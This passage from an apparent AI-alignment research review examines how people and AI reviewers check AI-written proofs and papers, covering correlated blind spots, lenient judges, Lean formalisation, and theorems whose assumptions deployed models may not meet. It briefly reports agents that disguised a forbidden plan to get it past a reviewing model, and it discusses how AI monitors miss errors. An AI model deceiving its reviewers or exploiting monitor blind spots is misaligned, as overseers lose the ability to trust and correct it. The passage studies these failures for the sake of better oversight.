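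Bowkis and colleagues give an example from experimental work. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might never think to look at the file name.

Strange mistakes can be easy to see, though. Anyone who reads "all odd numbers are prime" and thinks of 9 will object. *IMProofBench* reports that its graders recognised misconceptions that a professional in the area would be unlikely to have. But reviewers can't safely skim an AI proof, because an absurd claim may appear in a passage that no competent author would get wrong. Skimming human proofs was never very safe either, as Voevodsky's lemma shows. Some errors are also ordinary, such as the sign error behind OpenAI's October withdrawals.

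### Checking as the machine's assistant

Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, argue that checking AI proofs is harder than checking human ones. They borrow two terms from the writer Cory Doctorow. A chess player who prepares with a computer is a centaur, with a human head and a powerful body. A driver who supervises an autopilot is a reverse centaur, because the machine makes the decisions and the person only watches for mistakes. A mathematician who checks AI proofs is in the driver's position, and people are bad at staying alert for rare events.

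Part of Tanswell and Berg's argument is that mathematicians learned to check proofs by reading other mathematicians' work. Some studies suggest that they focus on the overall idea and ask whether the methods are suitable, trusting that the author wrote in good faith. Tanswell and Berg say this trust is misplaced with a language model, which imitates the style of careful writing whether or not the content is sound. They acknowledge that some eye-tracking studies suggest mathematicians read line by line. If so, AI proofs add less to mathematicians' work than the argument implies.

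Tanswell and Berg also expect the problem to get worse as models improve, because it is harder to stay vigilant when errors are rare. Readers may well catch a smaller share of errors, but that doesn't necessarily mean more errors will get through. Under the assumption used above, about 5.5% of all proofs in the Open Proof Corpus would be wrong proofs that human judges accepted. If a better model got only 5% of its proofs wrong and readers caught none of them, 5% of its proofs would contain undetected errors, slightly less than before.

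If the better model also writes a hundred times as many proofs, the number of undetected errors rises about ninetyfold, even though each proof is more reliable.

### More papers than anyone can read

Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, imagines an AI that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, of which 99 are correct. Kontorovich, a number theorist on an advisory board for Lean, wouldn't rely on it, because someone would have to read all 100 papers to find the bad one and might still miss it. Readers can decide which human authors to trust from signs such as the quality of the writing and the handling of awkward cases, but these signs don't help when all the papers come from one source and look equally polished. Kontorovich would prefer ten papers a year with formal proofs, provided that people could read and understand the formal statements.

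Missed errors are a particular risk for a conclusion that needs many papers to be right. If a safety assessment depends on 200 papers and each has an independent 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 13%. Bowkis and colleagues add that reviewers under pressure to get through a lot of work will catch fewer errors in each paper.

A developer doesn't have to rely on every paper an agent writes, and could instead ask for an argument that rests on five results and have experts spend a month on each. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an agent picks the five, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter. They suggest research on a more ambitious version, in which an agent writes a few new papers to convey the findings of a large collection. A second agent would then try to predict the conclusions of the original papers from the new ones alone.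 Its success would show how much the new papers had preserved, but not whether the original conclusions were right.

### Errors that many papers share

Bowkis and colleagues give an example of ten papers that each offer evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong, and these chances are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on one theory of how agents behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, they could all be wrong 10% of the time.

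A reviewer who receives one of these papers may have nothing to object to, since it could be reasonable for that paper to assume the theory. The mistake is counting the papers as separate pieces of evidence, and only someone who looks at the whole collection can notice it.

*The Mathematician's Assistant* summarises results from the Open Proof Corpus showing that models are significantly worse at finding errors in their own proofs than in those of other models. Agents with the same weights are likely to share blind spots, so a second copy of a model can miss an error the first one made, leaving more for the human reader to catch.

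Human researchers make correlated errors too. Bowkis and colleagues mention the luminiferous aether, a medium that 19th-century physicists thought light waves needed, and which most of them accepted without good evidence. One advantage of shared errors is that finding one can expose the rest, as happened with OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts. An unstated assumption is much harder to trace than a faulty calculation, so requiring agents to list the assumptions behind each result would help.

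### Arguments that people can't follow

The last of the five reasons is that a solution to alignment might use concepts foreign to human thinking. The closest real case so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean written with Claude. Fukui reports that Alpöge hadn't yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and thought it wrong to post an enormous document that nobody could read. Lean's developers and the Mathlib Initiative certified the statement and proof the next day, although no one had written the argument out for human readers.

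An argument that nobody can follow when it appears may be readable a year later, and this proof has since become a little easier to approach. Within five days, someone had produced a version of about 113,000 lines, roughly 150 times shorter than the original. A 265-page guide is also available, though it relies on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

In this case, however, everyone already understood the statement. If an agent defines safety in terms of concepts that people don't have, shortening the proof won't help them understand what it proves. A developer could refuse to rely on such an argument, and then a hidden error would do no damage. But the developer would need other evidence that the model is safe, and would be tempted to accept the argument if there was no other evidence.

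### How quickly people found errors in 2026

Public scrutiny worked quickly several times in late 2026. Someone found the sign error within a day of OpenAI's October release. Dozens of people, including Andrew Sutherland, who edits a number theory journal, rebuilt the Riemann hypothesis proof on their own machines within a day of getting the code. Even before AI, mathematicians could check a claim quickly if it was important enough. Klowden and Tao recall that when Edward Nelson claimed in 2011 that the basic axioms of arithmetic contradict one another, others pointed out a subtle flaw and Nelson withdrew the claim.

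These cases show that people can find errors in AI-written mathematics, but the conditions were close to the best possible. The problems were famous and exactly stated, many experts wanted to look, and for the Riemann hypothesis a computer did most of the checking. Fukui doubts that the same files from an unknown author would have attracted so many volunteers by the next morning. A lemma about corrigibility on page 40 of an internal report would attract far fewer, and the developer might not be able to publish it.

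The time it takes to find the first error is also a poor predictor of how long the others will last. Readers find the easiest errors first, and others can last for years, as the one in Voevodsky's lemma did.

### Whether machine checking saves attention

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, think the October release damaged mathematics even where it was correct. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which they read the proof, criticise it, simplify it and use it in their own work. That process depends on limited human attention. AI has made proofs very easy to produce without making them easy to understand, so the large number of manuscripts forces mathematicians to spend their time sorting through a company's output.

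They don't think Lean solves this. One objection is that the checker is software and may have bugs, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed. Another is that a proof nobody can read shows only whether the result was verified, and teaches no methods that people can use elsewhere.

Their objection about definitions is the most relevant one for alignment theory. Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces is $V-E+F=2$, where $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8, 12 and 6, which gives 2. A cube with a smaller cubic hole sealed inside it has 16, 24 and 12, which gives 4, and a picture frame gives 0. Euler had assumed a solid without holes or cavities but had no formal way to say so. Mathematicians took about a century of counterexamples and argument to arrive at a definition that excluded these cases, and a proof assistant couldn't have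 chosen it for them.

DeMillo and Lipton propose that a company that thinks its AI has proved something important test the result by presenting it at an American Mathematical Society meeting. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts for short talks, so the company could submit one and send a person to explain the result, defend the definitions and take questions.

The usual reply to critics of machine checking is that it saves the human attention they want to protect. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) points out that reading and checking proofs takes an enormous amount of work. DeMillo and Lipton predicted that provers would always report failure on truly interesting theorems, but the Riemann hypothesis has shown that they were wrong.

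Fukui's experience is a more modest example of saving reviewers' attention. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had written a 60-page argument that no 3-by-3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer declined to look for an error, saying that such proofs almost always contain one and that few experts would agree to search for it, and suggested formalising the argument in Lean. Fukui did so with AI agents. The manuscript had shown that a certain polynomial isn't the square of another polynomial, but the argument needed the polynomial never to take a square value. The first claim doesn't imply the second. For example, $t^2+1$ isn't the square of a polynomial, but at $t=0$ it equals 1, a square number.

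Lean required Fukui to write the missing claim down as a separate hypothesis, but it was Fukui who then saw that nothing in the manuscript proved it. Anyone continuing work on the problem can now start from that hypothesis instead of page one of the manuscript. The formalization saved expert referees time, although it took Fukui several months.

Fukui concludes that machine checking shifts human attention to choosing the formal statement and understanding why it is true. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) takes a similar view of what survives from the 1979 argument, and stresses the change in scale. When machines can produce certified claims without limit, people will have far more formal statements to compare with their intended meaning.

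This seems right, and in alignment research it more than partly vindicates DeMillo and Lipton. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was safe to rely on because experts had examined it years before the proof. They had found a problem in an early version, which depended on the junk value that Lean gives the zeta function at a point where it is undefined. If that value had been 0, that version would have been trivially false. Experts could give that much attention to one famous statement. An agent that invents a definition of corrigibility and proves a theorem about it the same afternoon gives reviewers a statement that nobody has examined, and Fukui says that a statement chosen by the author of its proof deserves more scrutiny.

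When a verified proof is too hard for most of its readers to absorb, the physics paper *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026) recommends that they independently check whether the formal statement matches the physical claim, then rederive enough of the key steps by familiar methods to see what the proof is doing. Reviewers of alignment theory could do the same, and they should start with the definitions, since a proof assistant's kernel can check the steps.

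## Whether AI reviewers notice

AI reviewers could relieve the shortage of human attention. They are cheap, they don't get bored, and they can read the same proof a dozen times. But they may overlook the same errors as the AI systems whose work they check.

### How a model reviews a proof

An AI reviewer's prompt contains the problem, the proof and instructions. The instructions may include a rubric, which lists what earns marks and what loses them, such as a missing case. The model writes an analysis, quotes any step it marks as wrong, and ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect. The same model can give different verdicts on the same proof, so people often run it several times and take a vote.

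A false alarm is an objection to something that is right, and a miss is a flaw that the reviewer accepts. A reviewer can avoid all misses by rejecting every proof, or all false alarms by accepting every proof. Many studies therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, which is 50% for either strategy. A reviewer that accepts 95% of correct proofs and rejects 75% of flawed ones scores 85%. One that accepts 75% of correct proofs and rejects 95% of flawed ones gets the same score, although it is much safer for anyone who plans to rely on the proofs.

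### Competition proofs

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, April 2026) compared two leading models of the time, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open models, two versions each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5. The models judged AI-written proofs of olympiad-level problems from three collections, IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench. Human experts had already graded every proof. Where they had given marks out of 7, only a 7 counted as correct.

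Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the smaller Qwen model to 87.7% for Gemini. The smaller models were also up to 25 points less self-consistent (three runs with the same prompt agreed less often). They did worse mostly because they missed more flaws. Their miss rate was on average 13.3 points higher than the leading models', while their false alarm rate differed by only 1.1 points.

The prompt's wording made a large difference. One prompt requiring strict step-by-step checking brought misses close to zero for most models, but it also led them to reject many correct proofs. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by about 27 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model checking one step at a time may overlook the justification for that step elsewhere in the proof.

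Models that accepted a flawed proof often either repeated the bad step and declared it valid, or supplied the missing argument themselves and credited it to the author. AI translators similarly repair proofs without saying so when translating them into Lean. One specialised prompt uses this tendency by asking the model to repair the proof, and to reject it if it needed any repair.

Another prompt has the model look for small counterexamples to each lemma. For instance, a proof might rely on the lemma that any tree (a connected network without loops) can be split into two parts of similar size by removing one link. A star with nine outer points joined to a centre is a counterexample, because removing any link leaves parts of one and nine points.

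An AI agent searched for prompts of this kind and found 12. GPT-OSS-120B identified the error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs under at least one of them. This overstates how well the method works, because the agent had tuned the prompts on those same 140 proofs and another model had written the answer key. Some of the prompts also wrongly rejected more than a third of correct proofs. The harshest prompt found 108 of the errors on its own.

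The final version was more balanced. It used eight different prompts across 12 runs and accepted a proof if at least eight runs approved. On ProofBench, it raised the smaller Qwen model's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. Running the best single prompt 12 times did worse, as did merging all the prompts into one long prompt. So using different prompts seems to help more than repeating the same one.

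Naik and colleagues conclude that people don't need the strongest models to verify proofs. That is fair if accepting a flawed proof is as bad as rejecting a correct one. With the improved prompts, GPT-OSS-120B missed 14% of the flawed proofs in IMO-GradingBench, while GPT-5.2 missed 5% but rejected more correct proofs. Someone checking a lemma for a safety assessment should prefer GPT-5.2, because missing a flaw is the worse mistake there.

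### Euclid, re-proved and re-checked

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies that let us compare an AI judge's objections with expert opinion. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to prove each of the 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* three times. An AI judge then compared each of the 1,395 proofs with the one in Thomas Heath's standard English translation.

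The judge flagged 29 proofs as wrong, and two mathematically trained members of the team confirmed that 26 of them were. The three false alarms concerned two propositions about square numbers. Heath's proofs also cover cubes, so the judge marked proofs without cubes as incomplete, although the propositions don't mention them. Comparing against a trusted proof therefore caused some mistakes as well as preventing others.

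Claude then wrote new proofs for the 26 failed cases, using a summary of the error to avoid, and the study counts all 26 as resolved. It compares the new proofs with Heath's but doesn't report any expert review of the new ones.

The study provides much less evidence about misses. The judge passed 371 proofs that took a different route from Heath's, and the experts checked a random sample of 18. They found all 18 valid, though they called four of them borderline examples of a different route. The error rate among the 371 could still be as high as about 15% (at 95% confidence), which would mean more than 50 flawed proofs, twice as many as the experts confirmed. The experts sampled none of the other 998 proofs that passed.

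The judge's instructions also made it more likely to miss errors. The judge had to presume that a proof was valid, and could call it wrong only for a defect on a short list, such as a claim with nothing to support it. If the judge couldn't make a convincing case for an error, the proof passed. The judge also passed 64 proofs without examining their reasoning, because they cited exactly the same earlier results as Heath's. Most of these are probably valid, since they prove the easiest propositions, but a proof can cite the right theorems and still misuse one.

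The judge found no errors in 465 proofs by Claude Fable 5.1 or in another 465 by GPT-6 Astra. This is plausible, since newer models should do better on Euclid, but the judge is lenient and may have missed errors.

### Two flawed proofs, four verdicts

In July, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a much smaller test for *MathCoPilot*, an assistant for working mathematicians. They wrote polished but wrong proofs of two theorems about the numerical solution of differential equations. One proof used an equation that holds only for functions built from polynomial pieces, and applied it to a function that generally isn't. The other treated the size of an error as a linear quantity, which is wrong because the size stays the same when the error changes sign, whereas a linear quantity would change sign too.

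Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each rejected both proofs and identified the planted mistake. Gemini did so even though it had produced acceptable Lean proofs of these theorems in only two of six attempts, which suggests that finding a flaw can be easier than building a proof.

Four correct verdicts are very weak evidence of how often the models miss errors. A reviewer that misses half of all flaws would get four independent cases right one time in 16. The test used only two different proofs, and if both models find the same flaws easy, the chance is closer to one in four. The test also reports no sound proofs, so it can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate, and a program that always answered "incorrect" would have matched all four verdicts. Only the models' explanations show that they did better than such a program.

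### Feedback for authors at STOC and ICML

In larger trials at conferences, Google offered authors a private review of their papers before the submission deadline, first at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and then at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. The reviewer, now called the Paper Assistant Tool, divides a paper into sections, spends more computing time on the difficult ones, and merges the results into one report. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that authors opted in for more than 80% of the papers submitted to STOC.

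*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports what authors said after the tool reviewed over 4,700 submissions across the two conferences.

| Authors' answer | STOC (124 replies) | ICML (733 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback was mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| It found significant errors in the theory that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

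These figures are impressive for work by specialists. One STOC author described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", and fixing it took seven or eight pages of new material. A patient reader is most useful for catching errors like this, which experts stop seeing because they know what they meant to write.

But more than 40% of the STOC authors who replied wouldn't call the feedback mostly factual, and false claims that a proof was wrong were among the most common problems. The authors could filter out these claims because they knew their own proofs well, but a manager reading an AI review of an AI's paper could not. The replies also cover fewer than one in five submissions, and authors can't report errors that neither they nor the tool noticed.

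Jayaram and colleagues measured how many errors AI reviewers miss, using 29 known errors in equations or proofs from 26 published papers in mathematics and computer science. A single reading by Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16, and the full tool, running on the same model, found 26. In one paper about infinite-dimensional spaces, the single reading accepted a false claim, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

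The tool's 90% is much higher than most results on real errors, including those for pseudo-formalisation. Some of the difference may come from the choice of papers. Gemini may also have learned about some of the errors in the Google test during training, since they are public. The test gives no false alarm rate, so it can't support the suggestion that preprint servers should run such a review on every submission.

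In April, NeurIPS (2026), another large machine learning conference, offered its authors the same tool. As in the earlier trials, the conference's reviewers don't see the feedback.

### Errors planted in research papers

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into papers from eight fields, though planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of them in a single reading and 71.6% with software that works through the paper a passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions, assumptions and claims. The software helped most with faulty reasoning and least with small edits to formulas. A running list of definitions should also help a reviewer notice when a term changes meaning, but the study didn't test this separately.

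The same software is available to the public, and users have voted on its comments. They gave 1.44 likes for each dislike, so about 41% of the votes were negative. Most complaints were about false alarms and trivial points.

Reviewers don't reliably find the worst mathematical errors either. Zubeldia and colleagues graded their planted errors by severity. On the astrophysics papers, the ten more capable reviewers found 47% of subtle mathematical errors and 59% of blatant ones. The sample is too small to rule out chance for this difference.

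Their comparison of prompts shows how closely false alarms and misses are linked. With a one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 74% of the mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers. A 471-word prompt specifying what to look for raised this to 90%, but on unaltered papers, the share of its objections that were clearly false rose from 9% to 17%. Nearly 6,000 words of instructions reduced the false share to 3%, but detection fell back to 76%.

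Errors of omission may be the hardest for AI reviewers to notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting important sentences. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 for about 30 cents a paper. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. One deletion included a statement that the authors had reported every measure they took, and no system flagged its absence.

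An undefined term is also an omission, so this is a bad sign for alignment theory, but only weak evidence. A missing disclosure in psychology is quite different from an undefined symbol, which a reviewer can find by listing the symbols. A phrase such as "the reward the policy optimises" is more worrying because it looks like a definition, so nothing seems to be missing.

### Blind spots that models share

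A rough test using results from Nguyen and colleagues suggests that different models tend to miss the same errors, as repeated runs of one model do. With their software, six models caught between 33% and 71.6% of the planted errors. All six missed 16.7% of the errors, compared with the roughly 0.7% expected if their misses had been independent.

Much of that gap could exist because some errors are hard for everyone, including people. The cause hardly matters to someone relying on the reviews. Adding five more models to GPT-5.5 usefully raised detection by about 12 points, but no vote among these six would have found the remaining errors.

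Accuracy and correlation both affect how often two reviewers miss the same flaw. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be their miss rates and $\rho$ the correlation between their misses. Then

$$P(\text{both miss})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this standard identity to ask whether pairing models from different families helps. They had 15 open models judge simple true and false claims, and read the verdicts from both the models' answers and their internal activity. With one method of reading the internal activity, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models from different families.

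Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of flaws. If their misses were independent, 1% of flaws would get past both. If the reviewers come from the same model family and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% get past both. Using reviewers from different families lowers the correlation to 0.26 and the share missed by both to 3.3%. Staying within one family but halving each reviewer's miss rate to 5% lowers that share to 2.0%, so in this example choosing better reviewers helps more than choosing reviewers from different families.

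The measurements are consistent with this. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, and pairs from different families 8.9%. With a second way of reading the internal activity, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4% for pairs from the same family. Gorbett and colleagues also cite Kohli's finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about as much independent information as two independent votes.

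Better AI reviewers may also be more likely to make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Using a different kind of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised grading model. None of the three studies was about checking proofs.

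More encouragingly, Zubeldia and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.27) on the astrophysics papers between the errors their own tool caught and those Claude caught when given tools and similar instructions. The correlation was close to zero for numerical errors. Their tool has to run certain checks, while Claude chose what to run, so reviewers that use different methods may overlap less in the errors they catch than reviewers from different developers.

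All of these experiments compare two reviewers reading someone else's work, but in automated research the author and the reviewer may both be AI systems. Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's writing. The most direct evidence comes from the Open Proof Corpus, in which models were worse at checking their own proofs. OpenAI's models also overlooked mistakes in all 11 preprints that Nie and colleagues later checked. A shared blind spot could explain this, but the outside checker may just have been more thorough.

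Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for shared errors that needs no answer key. Two models separately judge a claim and its exact opposite. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. Suppose both models accept the false statement in 10 out of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The test detects those 6 but misses the other 4, where the models are consistently wrong. A research team could apply this test to the lemmas in a paper, though a strong model that rarely contradicts itself would pass even if it believed a false lemma.

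### Reviewers that lean towards yes

Some models tend to approve whatever they read. Gorbett and colleagues compared the written answers of pairs of models. In just over half of the pairs, the two models' rates of accepting false claims added up to more than 100%, because the models were inclined to answer yes. Many of these models were small and old. Naik and colleagues found a habit that looks similar in all the models they examined, which repeated a flawed step and declared it valid.

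Confident prose may explain why reviewers miss these errors, since an AI author writes a wrong step as smoothly as a right one, but neither study can confirm this. Testing it would require giving reviewers the same flawed proof in a confident version and a hesitant one.

Rewards could make the problem worse. A reviewer trained on human verdicts would pick up people's blind spots, just as an author trained on them would. A programme that measures its progress by the number of accepted papers also has a reason to prefer a lenient reviewer. Nobody in the studies above trained a reviewer this way, so this is only an inference from incentives. Pressure on reviewers from authors is better documented, since a few of the agents that Chen and colleagues tested disguised a forbidden plan to get it past a reviewing model.

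Rewarding reviewers for every objection would produce more false alarms. It would be better to reward them for errors they can demonstrate, for example with a counterexample that anyone can check by hand. For an unstable definition, a reviewer could earn the same credit by giving two readings that fit the text but lead to different values.

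## Correct mathematics about the wrong thing

A safety argument can contain a valid proof and a faithful Lean translation of it, and still give no reason to think that a model is safe. In that case it lacks relevance, meaning that its formal objects don't fit the things its author says they describe. Checking faithfulness doesn't catch this, because it only compares the proof with its translation.

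A correct theorem can fail to support a claim about a real system because its assumptions don't hold for that system, or because its conclusion doesn't mean what the author takes it to mean. A proof checker can't detect either problem.

### A criterion proposed by GPT-5

In late 2025, the journal Physics Letters B published *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* by the physicist Stephen Hsu, who credits its main idea to GPT-5. Ordinary quantum mechanics is linear because the Hamiltonian, the operator that drives a system's evolution, doesn't depend on the system's current state. Hsu (2025) asked whether a nonlinear theory, whose Hamiltonian does depend on the state, could be compatible with relativity.

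Relativity has no preferred way of slicing spacetime into successive moments, so the Tomonaga–Schwinger formalism describes the state on any slice and pushes the slice forward a little at one point at a time. If $x$ and $y$ are too far apart for light to travel between them, pushing the slice forward at $x$ and then at $y$ must give the same result as pushing it at $y$ and then at $x$. Otherwise, the theory's predictions would depend on the choice of slices.

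Write $H(x)$ for the ordinary Hamiltonian at $x$ and $N_x$ for an added term that depends on the state. Hsu's paper derives the condition

$$[H(x)+N_x,\;H(y)+N_y]+i\hbar\,(\delta_yN_x-\delta_xN_y)=0$$

where $[A,B]$ means $AB-BA$, and $\delta_yN_x$ is the change in the added term at $x$ when the slice moves at $y$. The paper then applies this criterion to three nonlinear models. Two of them fail, including one by Kaplan and Rajendran in which the added term depends only on the past. In the remaining model, the added term at $x$ depends only on the average value of a field at $x$. This model passes if operators at distant points commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter. Hsu argued that nonlinear evolution would destroy that property, so this model would fail too.

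### What the criterion tests

Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, compared the three models with linear theories built in the same way.

| What the Hamiltonian is built from | Linear version | Nonlinear version |
|---|---|---|
| Terms that each involve one point | Passes | Passes |
| Terms that link distant points | Fails | Fails |
| Terms that link a point to its past | Fails | Fails |

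Making a theory nonlinear never changes the result. Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, concludes that the criterion tests whether a Hamiltonian is local, which is a different question from the one in the paper's title.

According to Oppenheim, Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had identified the real obstacle 35 years earlier. Suppose Alice and Bob share two particles with entangled spins that always come out opposite. Bob's Hamiltonian includes the nonlinear term $\lambda\langle Z\rangle Z$, where $Z$ is his particle's spin and $\langle Z\rangle$ is its average. At first the average is 0, so the term vanishes. If Alice measures her particle and finds it pointing up, Bob's must point down, so the average becomes −1 and the term becomes $-\lambda Z$. Alice's measurement has changed how Bob's particle evolves, however far away it is. The criterion misses this effect because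 it doesn't take entanglement into account.

In the first version of the blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), Oppenheim treated the paper as unnecessary, and added the objection that it was wrong only after a closer look.

In the comments on that post, Hsu replied that the Kaplan–Rajendran model fails the new conditions even though its inventors believe it avoids the earlier objection. Hsu suggested that the conditions may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks. Hsu also said that physicists still propose nonlinear theories, so the question is worth studying using field theory. This is a reasonable defence of the topic, but it doesn't address the fact that a linear theory with the same links to the past also fails the conditions.

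The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri partly defended the paper. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, Kajuri agreed that the criterion detects nonlocality, but thought it could still help rule out theories whose nonlocality is hidden in how they depend on the state. Kajuri had a different concern: a 1994 result by Torre and Varadarajan implies that the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation isn't well-defined in more than two dimensions. Hsu replied that this result concerns evolution between distant slices and doesn't affect the small local steps.

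### A false claim as well

Part of the paper may also be false. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, argues that the local nonlinear model satisfies the criterion after all. Hsu had reasoned that state-dependent evolution isn't unitary in the usual sense, so operators that commute now might not commute later. Diósi's answer is that once someone fixes the starting state, an ordinary unitary operator $U$ describes the evolution. Then

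$$[U^\dagger AU,\;U^\dagger BU]=U^\dagger[A,B]\,U$$

so if $[A,B]$ is zero at the start, it stays zero. Diósi (2026), in *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics*, later worked this out for any theory whose Hamiltonian depends on the state through averages.

*A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) also treats Hsu's analysis as rebutted. But it disputes Gisin's argument too, by proposing a nonlinear theory in which Alice's measurement affects Bob's local state only once light could have reached him. So physicists still disagree about whether nonlinearity conflicts with relativity. Oppenheim's objection to the criterion doesn't depend on who is right, because the linear and nonlinear versions get the same result.

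*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) points out that physics analyses have nothing comparable to Lean. If someone could have formalised enough field theory, Lean might have exposed the gap that Diósi found, but not the criterion's irrelevance.

### Other models had checked the work

As a precaution, Hsu had one model instance generate research steps and a separate instance verify them, a procedure he describes in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*. He used GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max, and The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* reports that he added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the final rounds of checking. The resulting paper then passed peer review.

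Oppenheim later asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper. None of them identified the problem until Oppenheim prompted them explicitly, and then GPT-5.1 agreed that the objection was central. This was an informal test of one paper, and the models are now a year old. Still, it suggests why checking each step wasn't enough, since correct steps can lead to an irrelevant criterion.

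Referees may also not have known which parts of the paper to suspect. Hsu wrote in the paper's acknowledgements that he used AI mainly to check results, format the text and explore related work. A commenter on Peter Woit's blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* was surprised that GPT-5 is credited with the research direction only in the companion article.

A simple control would have exposed the problem. To test a criterion for nonlinearity, one can apply it to a linear theory and a nonlinear theory that are otherwise alike and see whether the result changes. The same control works for alignment metrics. For example, a deception metric should give different results for an honest model and a copy trained to deceive, but the same result for the honest model and a copy that has only learned to write longer answers.

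### Theorems about agents that nobody has deployed

In alignment research, a correct theorem often doesn't apply to the deployed model because the model doesn't satisfy its assumptions. Suppose someone proves that an agent with a fixed reward will accept being switched off if being off has a higher reward than every alternative. The proof takes one line, because the agent picks the option with the highest reward. But a deployed language model may have no fixed reward in this sense. Its choices could depend on the wording of a request or on what happened earlier in the conversation.

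To connect the theorem to the model, the author needs to write the assumption down as a claim about the model: there is one function $R$ such that, in every context, the model chooses the available option with the highest $R$. This claim has consequences that researchers can test. If the model prefers finishing a task to pausing, pausing to being switched off, and being switched off to finishing, then

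$$R(\text{finish})>R(\text{pause})>R(\text{off})>R(\text{finish})$$

which is impossible. Models are somewhat random, so researchers would have to repeat each choice many times. They should also offer the same choices in other settings, such as a role-play or the middle of a long coding task. If the choices stay consistent, some fixed reward fits them, but many different rewards may fit equally well, as with the policy in the alignment score. The claim that $R$ rates "off" highest needs evidence of its own.

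Another common kind of theorem is about a metric on test prompts. If researchers draw 3,000 prompts at random and the model behaves badly on none of them, they can be 95% confident that it behaves badly on less than about 0.1% of prompts from the same source. The statistics are correct, but users may send different prompts. Suppose 1% of deployed prompts are long tasks of a kind missing from the test, and the model behaves badly on 20% of those and never otherwise. The true rate is then 0.2%, twice the limit calculated from the test.

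A weaker assumption can sometimes still give a limit. If no kind of prompt is more than five times as common in deployment as in the test, the limit becomes 0.5%. This limit doesn't cover kinds of prompt that the test left out completely, but it depends on a number that someone can check instead of the assumption that the test is representative.

| Assumption | How to test it | What a pass leaves open |
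|---|---|---|
| One fixed reward explains the model's choices | Look for cycles, and for choices that change with the context | Which reward it is, and what happens in contexts nobody tried |
| Test prompts are a random sample of deployed prompts | Train a classifier to tell the two apart | Later changes in how people use the model |
| The model behaves the same in tests as in deployment | Run the same prompts with and without signs of a test | Signs of a test that the researchers overlooked |
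| The scorer catches every bad response | Plant bad responses, and have people grade a sample | Bad responses that people also miss |

Some of these tests will fail, which is useful because a failure shows which theorem to stop relying on. If nobody writes an assumption down, it can stay in a safety assessment indefinitely.

### Experiment, proof and thinking about it

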